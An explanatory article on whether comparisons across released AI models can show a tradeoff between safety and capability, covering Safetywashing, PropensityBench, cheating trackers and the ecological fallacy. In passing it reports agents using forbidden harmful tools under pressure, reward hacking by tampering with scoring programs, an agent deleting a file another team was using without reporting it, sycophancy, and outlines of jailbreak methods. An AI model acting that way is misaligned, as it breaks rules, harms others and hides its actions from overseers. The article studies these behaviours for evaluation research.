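# What comparisons across AI models can show about a tradeoff between safety and capability

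## What a tradeoff between safety and capability would mean

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Developers want them to be capable, which means knowing things, reasoning well and finishing the job. They also want them to be safe, which in this field means refusing to help with crimes, being honest, resisting attempts to trick them, and doing no harm when they work on their own. Developers get much of this safety from extra training after the main training run. People have long worried that this extra training makes models less capable, so that a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests also gets worse at harmless ones.

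Researchers can look for a tradeoff between safety and capability in two ways. They can take one model, make it safer, and test it before and after. Or they can test many models that companies have already released and see whether the safer ones are also less capable. The second method is popular because it costs less and needs no access to anyone's training process, but it is far from clear that it measures the same thing as the first.

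### How researchers score models

A *capability score* is a number that summarises how well a model does on tests of knowledge, reasoning or task completion. The simplest kind averages results from a couple of exams. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of safety tests for AI agents, puts results from two exams on a common scale and takes their mean. It uses 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, an exam in graduate-level science.

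*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combines models' results on twelve tests into one capability score. It first rescales each test so that the models' scores have mean 0 and variance 1. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most across models. A model's value on that sum is its capability score. Llama-3 70B Instruct scores 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scores −7.56. For chat models, this score captures about 71% of the variation across the twelve tests, which is a decent reason to think that one number can roughly stand for "capability".

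A *safety score* comes from a test of harmful, dishonest or otherwise unwanted behaviour, scaled so that higher means safer. If attacks on a model succeed 30% of the time, its score is 70%. Studies calculate these scores in different ways. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) mostly measures the share of responses that meet some criterion, such as refusing an unsafe instruction, and averages the results across tests on a scale from 0 to 1. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) persistently pressures models to break Japanese medical ethics and uses two other language models to grade every reply from 1 to 10. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of the AI company Anthropic describes a third method, in which one AI agent tries to lure the model into misbehaving and a separate model judges the transcript. Leike considers this metric very imperfect but still the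 best available.

Safety scores are less reliable than capability scores. R-Judge, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on the headline metric, higher than five of the 21 real models. Another test, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and scores it by how much of each task it leaves undone, regardless of whether it refused. An agent that tries to do harm and fails can therefore score the same as one that refuses. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B has the highest AgentHarm safety score and the second-lowest science score. Its safety score may reflect either good behavior or an inability to complete the harmful tasks.

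### What a correlation over models measures

With both scores in hand for a set of models, researchers compute a *cross-model correlation*, usually with one version of each model. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely the points fall along a straight line. Many studies prefer Spearman's rank correlation, which throws away the scores and keeps only their order. Rank the models by capability, rank them again by safety, and see how well the two rankings agree: +1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order. Without ties the formula is

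ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Ranks suit this kind of data, because nobody knows whether going from 50 to 60 on some test is as big a step as going from 80 to 90.

The result describes the particular models compared, and it can mislead when there are few of them. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across their first seven models and took it for a tradeoff. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of +0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower.

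### Four questions

"Is there a tradeoff between safety and capability?" can mean any of these:

- (a) Do more capable models tend to score as safer?
- (b) What happens to safety when a developer makes a model more capable?
- (c) What happens to capability when a developer makes a given model safer?
- (d) What is the best attainable combination of the two for a fixed budget?

Question (a) is about a population of models, and a correlation answers it directly. Somebody choosing among finished products may need nothing more.

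Questions (b) and (c) are about causes. They compare a model with what it would have been if its developer had done one thing differently. To answer them, researchers need *variants*, which are versions of the same model that differ in a known respect, such as the amount of safety training. In an *ablation*, researchers train or run a model with and without one ingredient and hold the rest fixed. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of safety training in different languages, pairs each safety-trained model with an unaligned counterpart for this reason. The counterparts are edited copies of four released models, with the internal direction that drives refusals projected out of the weights. They are reasonable substitutes for models that never had the safety training if, as the paper holds, the edit leaves most other abilities intact.

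Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the "alignment tax" as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. This difference can also be zero or negative. The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment may leave capability unchanged or even increase it.

(b) and (c) can have different answers. Liu and colleagues compared two medical models with the general-purpose Qwen3 models their developer had built them from. Training meant to add medical skill lowered the safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 at the smaller size and from 6.40 to 4.85 at the larger. These results don't show that restoring safety would reduce medical skill, because the developer may not have tried to restore it.

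Question (d) is about a *frontier*, the set of best attainable combinations of safety and capability for a fixed budget and state of knowledge. On the frontier, more of one means less of the other by definition, but a developer below it can have more of both. A loss found in an ablation may therefore come from a poor method rather than from the frontier. Sun and colleagues changed standard safety training so that each update left out the part that would, to a first approximation, damage general abilities. On one model, the average gain across their safety and general tests combined rose from about 34% to about 43%, so the standard method had left room for improvement.

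*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a result that is harder to interpret. Across many variants of four models, changes in safety and changes in helpfulness fell roughly along one downward line, which accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). No variant became both safe and helpful, even though the training data included behaviour from GPT-5.1, which was both. The line therefore shows what that training procedure achieved, and the paper leaves open whether the obstacle was the procedure, the amount of data or something more fundamental.

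### Three models, two variants each

A made-up example illustrates the difference between (a) and (c). Suppose three models, small, medium and large, each come in a standard variant and a variant with more safety training. Each variant has a pair of scores, capability first and safety second. In the first scenario, added safety lowers every model's capability by 5 points, and in the second it doesn't lower capability.

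| Variant | Safety costs 5 points | Safety is free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small, standard | (50, 60) | (50, 60) |
| Small, safer | (45, 70) | (50, 70) |
| Medium, standard | (70, 75) | (70, 75) |
| Medium, safer | (65, 85) | (70, 85) |
| Large, standard | (85, 88) | (85, 88) |
| Large, safer | (80, 95) | (85, 95) |
| Spearman correlation | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.84 | 0.92 |

In the first version, making any of the models safer makes it less capable. Yet across all six points, safety and capability have a strong positive rank correlation. Each variant's two ranks differ by one place, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. The correlation is positive because capability differs much more between models than within them. In the table, the models are 15 or 20 points apart, while safety training changes each model's capability by only 5.

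In the second version, there is no tradeoff and the correlation is slightly higher. Researchers would report both correlations as "strongly positive", and with six data points and ordinary measurement noise, nobody could tell the two versions apart.

The problem is worse when a comparison includes only one version of each model, as most do. Suppose every developer releases only the safer variant. If safety training lowers each model's capability by 5 points, the capability and safety scores are (45, 70), (65, 85) and (80, 95). If it doesn't affect capability, they are (50, 70), (70, 85) and (85, 95). Shifting every capability score by the same amount doesn't change the correlation, so the rank correlation is 1 in both cases. It would still be 1 if safety training had lowered every model's capability by 20 points, or raised it by 20. As long as the change is the same for every model, the correlation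 across released models can't show its size or direction. A change that varies between models does affect the correlation, but its effect is mixed with the effects of everything else that varies between them.

Comparing the large model with the small one does not help locate the frontier either. The two worlds differ in whether (85, 95) is attainable at the large model's budget, and the comparison provides no evidence about that.

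None of this shows that safety is expensive. The free world is one of the two worlds that fit the data.

### Reading the correlation as a price

Even if safer models are also more capable, making a model safer may still reduce its capability. Liu and colleagues plotted 22 models and found that most of the commercial ones did well on both safety and a medical exam. They took this to demonstrate that the two are "not inherently conflicting objectives". They are right in the sense that a model can score high on both. But the imaginary developer's model at (80, 95) also scores high on both, and the developer gave up 5 points to get there.

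Developers make the same pairing in their announcements. In a 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the model appeared to be its best-aligned release so far and was significantly more capable than any earlier one. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both comparisons are between different models, and a new model usually differs from an old one in many ways. Leike comes closer to question (c) by arguing that simple interventions are very effective at making models behave better, which is a claim about the effect of a particular change. However, the evidence offered is about reductions in misbehaviour and does not compare capability before and after the change.

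Researchers also use correlations across models to argue that safety reduces capability. *ELBench* (2026), a set of tests for models in education, reports a strong negative correlation between safety and teaching across nine models, and suggests that refusal training reduces the openness that good teaching needs. Deniz and colleagues found that models with stronger safety behaviour also refuse more harmless requests, and call this a "safety tax". Both may be correct about the mechanism, but a correlation across different models is no better at proving that safety reduces capability a lot than at proving that it reduces it only a little.

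The difference affects decisions. A regulator who believes there is no tradeoff will expect safety rules to cost companies almost nothing, and will discount their complaints. A company that believes there is one has a reason to do less about safety, particularly if a competitor is close behind. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave alone the safety problems that will probably go away as models become more capable, which is sound advice only if making a model more capable really does remove those problems. Their wording also shows how easily the questions can be confused. They write that a negative correlation indicates that "models obtain worse safety properties as upstream model capabilities increase", which could describe either a pattern across a population of models or a causal effect.

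The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found almost no relation between models' science scores and how well they withstood attacks (R² = 0.097). According to the institute, this is because the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources its developer puts into them. If that is right, a chart of released models largely shows which companies worked hard on safeguards, and it doesn't show how much capability they lost by doing so.

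## What studies across many released models have found

Ren and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind. Their 2024 paper, "Safetywashing", is named after the practice of passing off a gain in capability as a gain in safety, and they wanted to know which safety tests make that easy. If bigger models automatically do better on a test, a developer can train a bigger model and report the higher score as safety progress. So they calculated how closely scores on dozens of safety tests correlate with general capability. They weren't trying to measure how much capability models lose when they are made safer, though other researchers have interpreted similar correlations that way.

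### How the study worked

Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models and 26 chat models, all with weights that anyone can download. A base model has had only the main training run and continues whatever text it is given. A chat model has had further training to hold a conversation, follow instructions and, usually, refuse some requests. The chat models range from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

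For each group they went through the same steps:

1. They put the capability results in a table B, with one row per model and one column for each of twelve tests, so that B_ij is the score of model i on test j. The tests include school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles.
2. They put every column on a common scale, so that a test with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.
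3. They used principal component analysis to find a weight w_j for each test. A model's capability score is then Σ_j B_ij w_j. It captures 78% of the variation among base models, against 71% among chat models.
4. They ran the safety tests on the same models and calculated the Spearman correlation of each safety score with the capability score.
5. They repeated step 4 with training compute in place of the capability score.

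Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. When this number was unpublished, Ren and colleagues estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word. By this formula, a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²² operations to train. They had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models.

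A correlation of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Ren and colleagues point out that mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that are designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at about 0.82. The average correlation between any two of their own capability tests was 0.68. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low.

### Results for the models of 2024

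The table gives results for chat models. A plus sign means that more capable models scored as safer.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejects common misconceptions | +0.81 | +0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people tend to prefer | +0.79 | +0.80 |
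| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer social stereotypes | +0.29 | +0.03 |
| Jailbreaks, automatic suffixes | Resists the attack | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Jailbreaks, written by people | Resists the attack | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Jailbreaks, written by another model | Resists the attack | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
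| WMDP, chemistry | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.81 | −0.83 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The three kinds in the table all target the same 410 harmful or illegal behaviours. The first uses 1,405 templates that people had written and shared. The second uses a language model to write and refine the attack. The third adds a string of characters to the request. A program finds this string by searching for characters that make a harmful answer more likely.

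Ren and colleagues were worried by the safety tests at the top of the table, which correlate strongly with general capability. ETHICS has a correlation of 0.82 with the capability score. MMLU and MATH, two of the twelve tests that make up that score, have correlations of 0.83 and 0.62 with it. By this measure, ETHICS is about as good a test of general capability as MMLU. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests they examined have this problem.

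The label "safety test" is sometimes nearly arbitrary. GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, appears in the study as a test of "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Its correlation with capability is 0.78, which is unsurprising for a science exam. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, use a version of the exam as half of their capability score.

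The correlations in the middle of the table are less certain than those at the two ends. With 26 unrelated models and no real relationship, chance would produce a rank correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in twenty. Two of the three jailbreak correlations are within ±0.39. The true margin is probably wider, because eight of the 26 models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5 and so are related. It is reasonable to conclude that more capable chat models in 2024 were no better at resisting jailbreaks, but hard to be confident that they were worse.

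Ren and colleagues note that MACHIAVELLI scores hardly changed from one model to the next. The correlation of −0.50 depends only on the order of the scores, so it can occur even when they are nearly identical.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

ETHICS and sycophancy are both meant to be about good conduct, but they are at opposite ends of the table. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because ETHICS tests knowledge, while sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI test *propensity*, which is what a model tends to do. A model scores well on ETHICS by recognising which actions people consider wrong, and larger models know more about nearly everything, including this. The sycophancy test requires a model to give an answer that the user won't like, and knowing more doesn't guarantee that it will.

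The correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability depends on how the test is scored. The test has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, a model has to pick the true answer, and the correlation is 0.81. In another version, the model writes its own answer and a second model judges whether it is true, and the correlation is 0.33. A model can do well on this version by declining to comment, since a non-answer contains nothing false. When Ren and colleagues also required the answer to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.73.

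The same thing happens with BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so a biased model will answer with a stereotype. On these questions, the correlation between safety and capability is −0.37. Other questions include the missing information, which makes them ordinary reading comprehension, and the correlation on those is +0.77. BBQ's creators included the second kind only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

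They call their distinction helpful for discussion, but say that nobody should rely on it without measuring the correlation for the test in question. This caution seems right, and the newer results below support it. "Propensity" covers many different tendencies, and there is no obvious reason for all of them to get worse, or better, as models improve.

The hazardous-knowledge results at the bottom of the table are the easiest to explain. WMDP is a multiple-choice exam on biology, chemistry and computer security, with questions chosen because the knowledge could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. The safety score is the exam score reversed, so a model with more right answers gets a lower safety score. Reversing a variable changes the sign of a rank correlation but not its size, so if accuracy on the biology questions correlates with capability at +0.88, the safety score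 correlates with capability at −0.88.

So the correlation is negative almost by construction, because models that do well on other exams also do well on this one. A developer could break the pattern by removing the dangerous knowledge from a capable model, and Ren and colleagues regard WMDP as a good test because training a bigger model won't improve the safety score. But the −0.88 correlation doesn't show that capable models are more willing to help with a biological attack, since a model can know the answer and refuse to give it. It also doesn't show how removing the knowledge would affect the model's other abilities, which is what matters for a tradeoff within a single model.

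### Base models give some different answers

Ren and colleagues say that their results generally don't change much if they use base models instead of chat models. This is true of the tests at both ends of the table. TruthfulQA falls only from 0.81 to 0.70, and sycophancy stays at about −0.66. It isn't true of several tests in between:

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks, written by people | −0.79 | −0.31 |
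| Jailbreaks, automatic suffixes | −0.62 | −0.28 |
| Harmful requests with no jailbreak | −0.66 | −0.18 |
| MACHIAVELLI, ethical violations | +0.08 | −0.53 |
| BBQ, questions with missing information | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −0.32 | +0.29 |

In the last three rows the sign changes, although the two lists contain mostly the same models before and after chat training.

Differences in refusal training probably explain the results on harmful requests. A base model has had none, so a more capable one writes better answers to any request, including requests for instructions on committing a crime. Chat training teaches refusal, but some developers include more of it than others. A small model with a lot of refusal training can then score about the same as a large model with little, which would weaken the correlation.

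The sign changes on the last three tests are harder to explain, and some of these correlations are small enough to be noise. Still, a researcher with only the base models would conclude that more capable models show slightly less bias on BBQ's incomplete questions, while one with only the chat models would conclude the opposite.

### A safety score that turns into an accuracy score

The study's most instructive example is *calibration*, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model says it is 70% sure, it is right 70% of the time. This is a safety property because people need to know when to trust an answer. Researchers have two common ways to measure it, and a lower score is better on both.

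One is the Brier score. Suppose a question has K possible answers, and a model gives probability p_k to answer k. Let y_k be 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The Brier score is the average over all questions of

(1/K) Σ_k (p_k − y_k)².

The other is the root-mean-square calibration error, or RMS error. Group the model's answers by stated confidence c, and let a(c) be the share of answers in each group that are right. The RMS error is

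√E[(a(c) − c)²],

where E stands for the average over all answers. It is zero if the model is right exactly as often as it says it will be.

To see how the two measures relate, consider the simpler form of the Brier score that looks only at the model's confidence in the answer it chose. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))].

The first part is the square of the RMS error. The second, which Ren and colleagues call the refinement term, shrinks towards zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100% and does not depend on whether the model's stated confidence is correct.

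In this made-up example, model A gets 60% of questions right and always says it is 60% sure. Model B gets 95% right and always says it is 85% sure. The third row shows model B with its stated confidence corrected and its answers unchanged.

| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | RMS error | Refinement term | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
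| B | 95% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.0475 | 0.0575 |
| B, corrected | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

The Brier score works well for comparing two versions of one model but badly for comparing two different models. Model B has a far better score than model A, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B isn't, because B's answers are more accurate. The two versions of B give the same answers, so their refinement term is the same, and the whole improvement from 0.0575 to 0.0475 comes from better calibration.

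Real models show the same pattern. For this part of the study, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on each test instead of the capability score. The Brier score, reversed so that higher is better, correlates with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models on MMLU and at 0.99 across image-recognition models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The RMS error, also reversed, correlates with accuracy at only 0.20 on MMLU and 0.15 on ImageNet.

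They recommend the RMS error for both purposes, though it isn't completely free of the problem. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, its correlation with accuracy among chat models is 0.48, above their threshold for a low correlation. After a standard adjustment to the models' confidence, the correlation falls to −0.07.

Ren and colleagues found that chat models were worse calibrated than base models, with an RMS error 11.5% higher on average, but they saw no major change in the correlation between calibration and accuracy. Chat training seems to have damaged calibration in models generally, and someone who looked only at the correlation among chat models could not have detected this.

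### Newer models

The models in that study, with Llama-3 70B among the best, are now very old for this field. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues added OpenAI's GPT-4o and found a clear gap between it and all the others, so the study's main models were already behind the best in 2024. Correlations found among these models may not hold for current ones, in part because newer models also receive more safety work.

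*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve somewhat newer models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It was designed to measure what a model would do with a dangerous ability, whether or not the model has that ability yet. Each model was tested in 979 scenarios set in 32 made-up workplaces. In each scenario, the model had a job to finish and two simulated tools that could supposedly finish it. One was safe, and the other was a harmful tool that the instructions forbade, spelling out the damage it would do.

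The safe tool always returns an error, along with a notice that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. The model then receives up to twelve messages that put increasing pressure on it, from increasingly senior people. They may warn of a deadline or financial ruin, or offer the model more power. If the model uses the harmful tool at any point, the run ends and counts as a failure. The score is the percentage of runs that fail.

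This design avoids a weakness of AgentHarm, in which an incompetent agent can look safe. The harmful tool in PropensityBench needs no inputs, so even a weak model can use it.

The failure rates run from 10.5% for o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average of 46.9%. Yet when Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, they answered "no" more than 99% of the time. Nearly all of them would have received full marks on a test of whether they knew the rules. This is the best evidence so far that a model can know a rule and still tend to break it.

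Sehwag and colleagues measured capability using ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The Pearson correlation between capability and safety was about 0.10, with higher-rated models very slightly safer. The researchers conclude that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety under pressure.

This claim is too strong for twelve models. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.50 to +0.64 around the correlation of 0.10, so the true relationship could be substantial in either direction. The data do show that a high rating doesn't guarantee a low failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated near the top and had the highest failure rate, while Claude Sonnet 4 was also rated highly but failed only 12.2% of the time.

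The choice of capability score is also a bit awkward. Ren and colleagues' study uses the same website, then called LMSYS Chatbot Arena, as a test of alignment, which puts it on the safety side of the correlation. Both choices are defensible, since people vote for answers that are correct as well as answers that are pleasant.

Small changes to the test can also change failure rates a lot. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed 3.7% of the time without pressure messages, the third-lowest rate of the twelve models, and 77.8% of the time with them, the second-highest. The failure rate of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings about it.

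The most recent results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by taking shortcuts that make the task look finished, such as tampering with the program that scores it. This behaviour is known as reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

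The company ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Rates differed widely among three Google models: 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of all 20 models.

Here the more capable models seem to be safer. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The same two companies held the top five places in an October 2026 capability ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, which led that ranking with 58 points, cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). The same report lists openly downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst cheaters. In the October ranking,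 every downloadable model scored at least 12 points below Opus 5.5.

The two rankings cover different sets of models, so they show only a pattern among companies, and no one has calculated a correlation. The pattern could also mean that two companies with strong models have worked hard to stop cheating. But if it holds up, it undermines the idea that propensities get worse with capability, because cheating is a propensity, like sycophancy, and it seems to become less common as capability increases. Part of the reason may be that a model that can do a task honestly has less use for a shortcut.

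Measured cheating rates also depend on how much of the cheating is detected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses a second language model to read everything the tested model did and flag violations. The institute checked this monitor against examples people had found by hand, and treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If more capable models are better at cheating in ways the monitor misses, they will look safer than they are, and the correlation between capability and safety will look too favourable. Correcting for this requires knowing how the misses differ between models.

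### Why there is no single correlation

In these studies, whether more capable models were safer depended on which safety property the researchers measured, so there is no single correlation between safety and capability across models. More capable models recognised moral norms better, but they also flattered users more and knew more about biological weapons. The newest models seem to cheat less.

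An overall safety score can combine several tests. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, uses five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. An index like this can help a customer choose a model, but its correlation with capability depends partly on how much weight each test gets.

Suppose a researcher takes two safety tests, A and B, rescales both to variance 1, and gives them weights w and 1 − w. If their Pearson correlations with capability are r_A and r_B, the correlation of the combined score with capability is

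(w·r_A + (1 − w)·r_B) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the combined score. Since s is always positive, the sign depends only on the top line. Take r_A = 0.82 and r_B = −0.67, the values for ETHICS and sycophancy, and ignore for the moment that those are rank correlations. With a weight of 60% on ETHICS, the top line is +0.22, and more capable models come out safer. With a weight of 30% it is −0.22, and they come out less safe. At about 45% the relationship disappears. The models and their answers are the same in all three cases.

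## Why a relationship between models need not hold within a model

Even a solid correlation across models between capability and one safety test does not show how the two are related within each model. Social scientists had the same problem long before language models existed, because they had data on states and cities but wanted to know about individual people.

### Foreign birth and illiteracy in 1930

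*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the classic demonstration, using the 1930 United States census, which covered 97 million people aged ten or over. About 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. If foreign birth and illiteracy are each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, their correlation across individuals is +0.118.

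Robinson then correlated the percentage of foreign-born people with the percentage of illiterate people across areas. He did the same for race.

| Units compared | Foreign birth and illiteracy | Being Black and illiteracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | +0.118 | +0.203 |
| 48 states | −0.526 | +0.773 |
| 9 census divisions | −0.619 | +0.946 |

Someone who had only the state figures would wrongly conclude that immigrants were more literate than natives. The blog Healthcare Economist suggests that this pattern likely arose because immigrants tended to settle in richer states, where natives were more literate. Those states had many immigrants and few illiterate people, even though the immigrants there were less literate than the natives.

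This is possible because a group's percentages don't determine which members have which property. In a made-up state of 100 people, 20 are foreign-born and 10 are illiterate. All three rows below fit those totals.

| Illiterate foreign-born | Illiterate natives | Correlation inside the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | −0.17 |

The correlation over states uses only the 20% and the 10%, so it would be the same in all three cases.

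### How the two correlations fit together

Robinson also gave the exact relation between the correlations. Rearranged, it is

r = η_X η_Y r_between + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_within.

- r is the *pooled correlation*, which runs over all individuals and ignores their groups.
- r_between is the correlation between the group averages, with larger groups counting for more.
- r_within is the correlation that remains after subtracting each group's average from its members' scores.
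- η_X² is the share of the variance in X that lies between groups, meaning the variance of the group averages divided by the total variance. η_Y² is the same for Y.

The formula follows from splitting every score into its group's average plus the individual's deviation from it. The deviations average to zero in each group, so the covariance of X and Y is the covariance of the averages plus the covariance of the deviations. Dividing by the two overall standard deviations gives the formula's two terms.

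In the census, nearly all the variance is within divisions. A person is either illiterate or not, while the illiteracy rate was 1.1% in the Pacific division and no more than about 10% in any division. This limits the weight η_X η_Y to about 0.1 for foreign birth and illiteracy, so the between-division correlation of −0.619 has little effect on the pooled correlation, which stays positive.

For AI models the weights are probably the other way round. Treat each model as a group and its variants as the members. Capability differs enormously between a tiny model and a large one, and usually much less between two variants of the same model. Suppose that 90% of the variance in both scores lies between models, that the correlation between models is +0.8, and that the correlation within models is −0.8, so that safer variants of a model are usually less capable. Then

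r = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64.

The pooled correlation is strongly positive despite a severe tradeoff within the models. If there were no relationship within models, it would be 0.72. Varying r_within from −1 to +1 would only move it from 0.62 to 0.82. A researcher with a few dozen models couldn't reliably detect a difference of that size.

The earlier made-up example with small, medium and large models works the same way. When extra safety training lowers capability by 5 points, differences between the models account for 97% of the variance in capability and 85% of the variance in safety. The correlation is 1.00 between the models' averages and −0.99 within models. Combined with the variance shares, these give the pooled correlation of 0.84.

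The result depends heavily on the share of variance between models. Here it is for the same two correlations, +0.8 between models and −0.8 within them:

| Share of variance between models, both scores | Pooled correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | +0.64 |
| 70% | +0.32 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.32 |

The rows near the top of this table resemble a study that compares models of very different sizes. The rows nearer the bottom resemble a study of many variants of a few similar models, which could find a relationship of the opposite sign even if each model behaved the same in both studies.

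In Robinson's figures, correlations also tend to get stronger as the groups get larger. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy goes from −0.526 for states to −0.619 for divisions, and the correlation between race and illiteracy goes from 0.773 to 0.946. Averaging over more people removes differences that would otherwise obscure the pattern. By the same reasoning, companies' average scores will often correlate more strongly than the scores of their individual models, but they are even weaker evidence about what happens inside one model.

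### The ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox

Later writers called the mistake that Robinson warned about the *ecological fallacy*. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?*, a commentary on mortality research, describes it as wrongly assuming that an association between two group-level variables equals the association between the same variables in individuals. In statistics, "ecological" data are data on groups of people, often the populations of areas.

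*Simpson's paradox* is a pattern in which a relationship in the combined data disappears or reverses inside the groups that make up the data. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, illustrate it with simplified figures for admissions to graduate study at Berkeley:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faculty A | 820 of 900 (91%) | 680 of 700 (97%) |
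| Faculty B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Both | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |

Women did better than men in each faculty and worse overall, because more of them applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants.

The two ideas overlap, but the ecological fallacy is an error of reasoning, while Simpson's paradox is a feature of data. The paradox exists in the Berkeley figures whether or not anyone misreads them, and seeing it requires data from inside the groups. People usually commit the ecological fallacy because they don't have such data. They can also commit it when the correlation has the same direction among groups and individuals. Someone who took Robinson's 0.946 for the correlation between race and illiteracy in individuals would have the right sign but a figure more than four times too large.

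A positive correlation between safety and capability across models therefore does not prove that safety training does not reduce capability, even if that conclusion is true. Simpson's paradox would be present only if variants of the same model showed no relationship or a negative one.

### Cases where people differ from populations

These reversals are fairly common in psychology. According to Kievit and colleagues, people who respond faster on mental tasks are generally also more accurate, yet each person makes more mistakes when they speed up. Donzallaz, Stevenson and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models*, use a similar example about typing. Fast typists make fewer typos than slow ones, but each typist makes more typos when typing faster.

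Typing is probably the closest parallel to capability and safety. More skilled typists are both faster and more accurate, but a typist of fixed skill still has to trade speed against accuracy. The general reason, according to *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, a paper on statistics for psychology, is that two kinds of performance that draw on one resource can correlate positively between people simply because some people have more of it.

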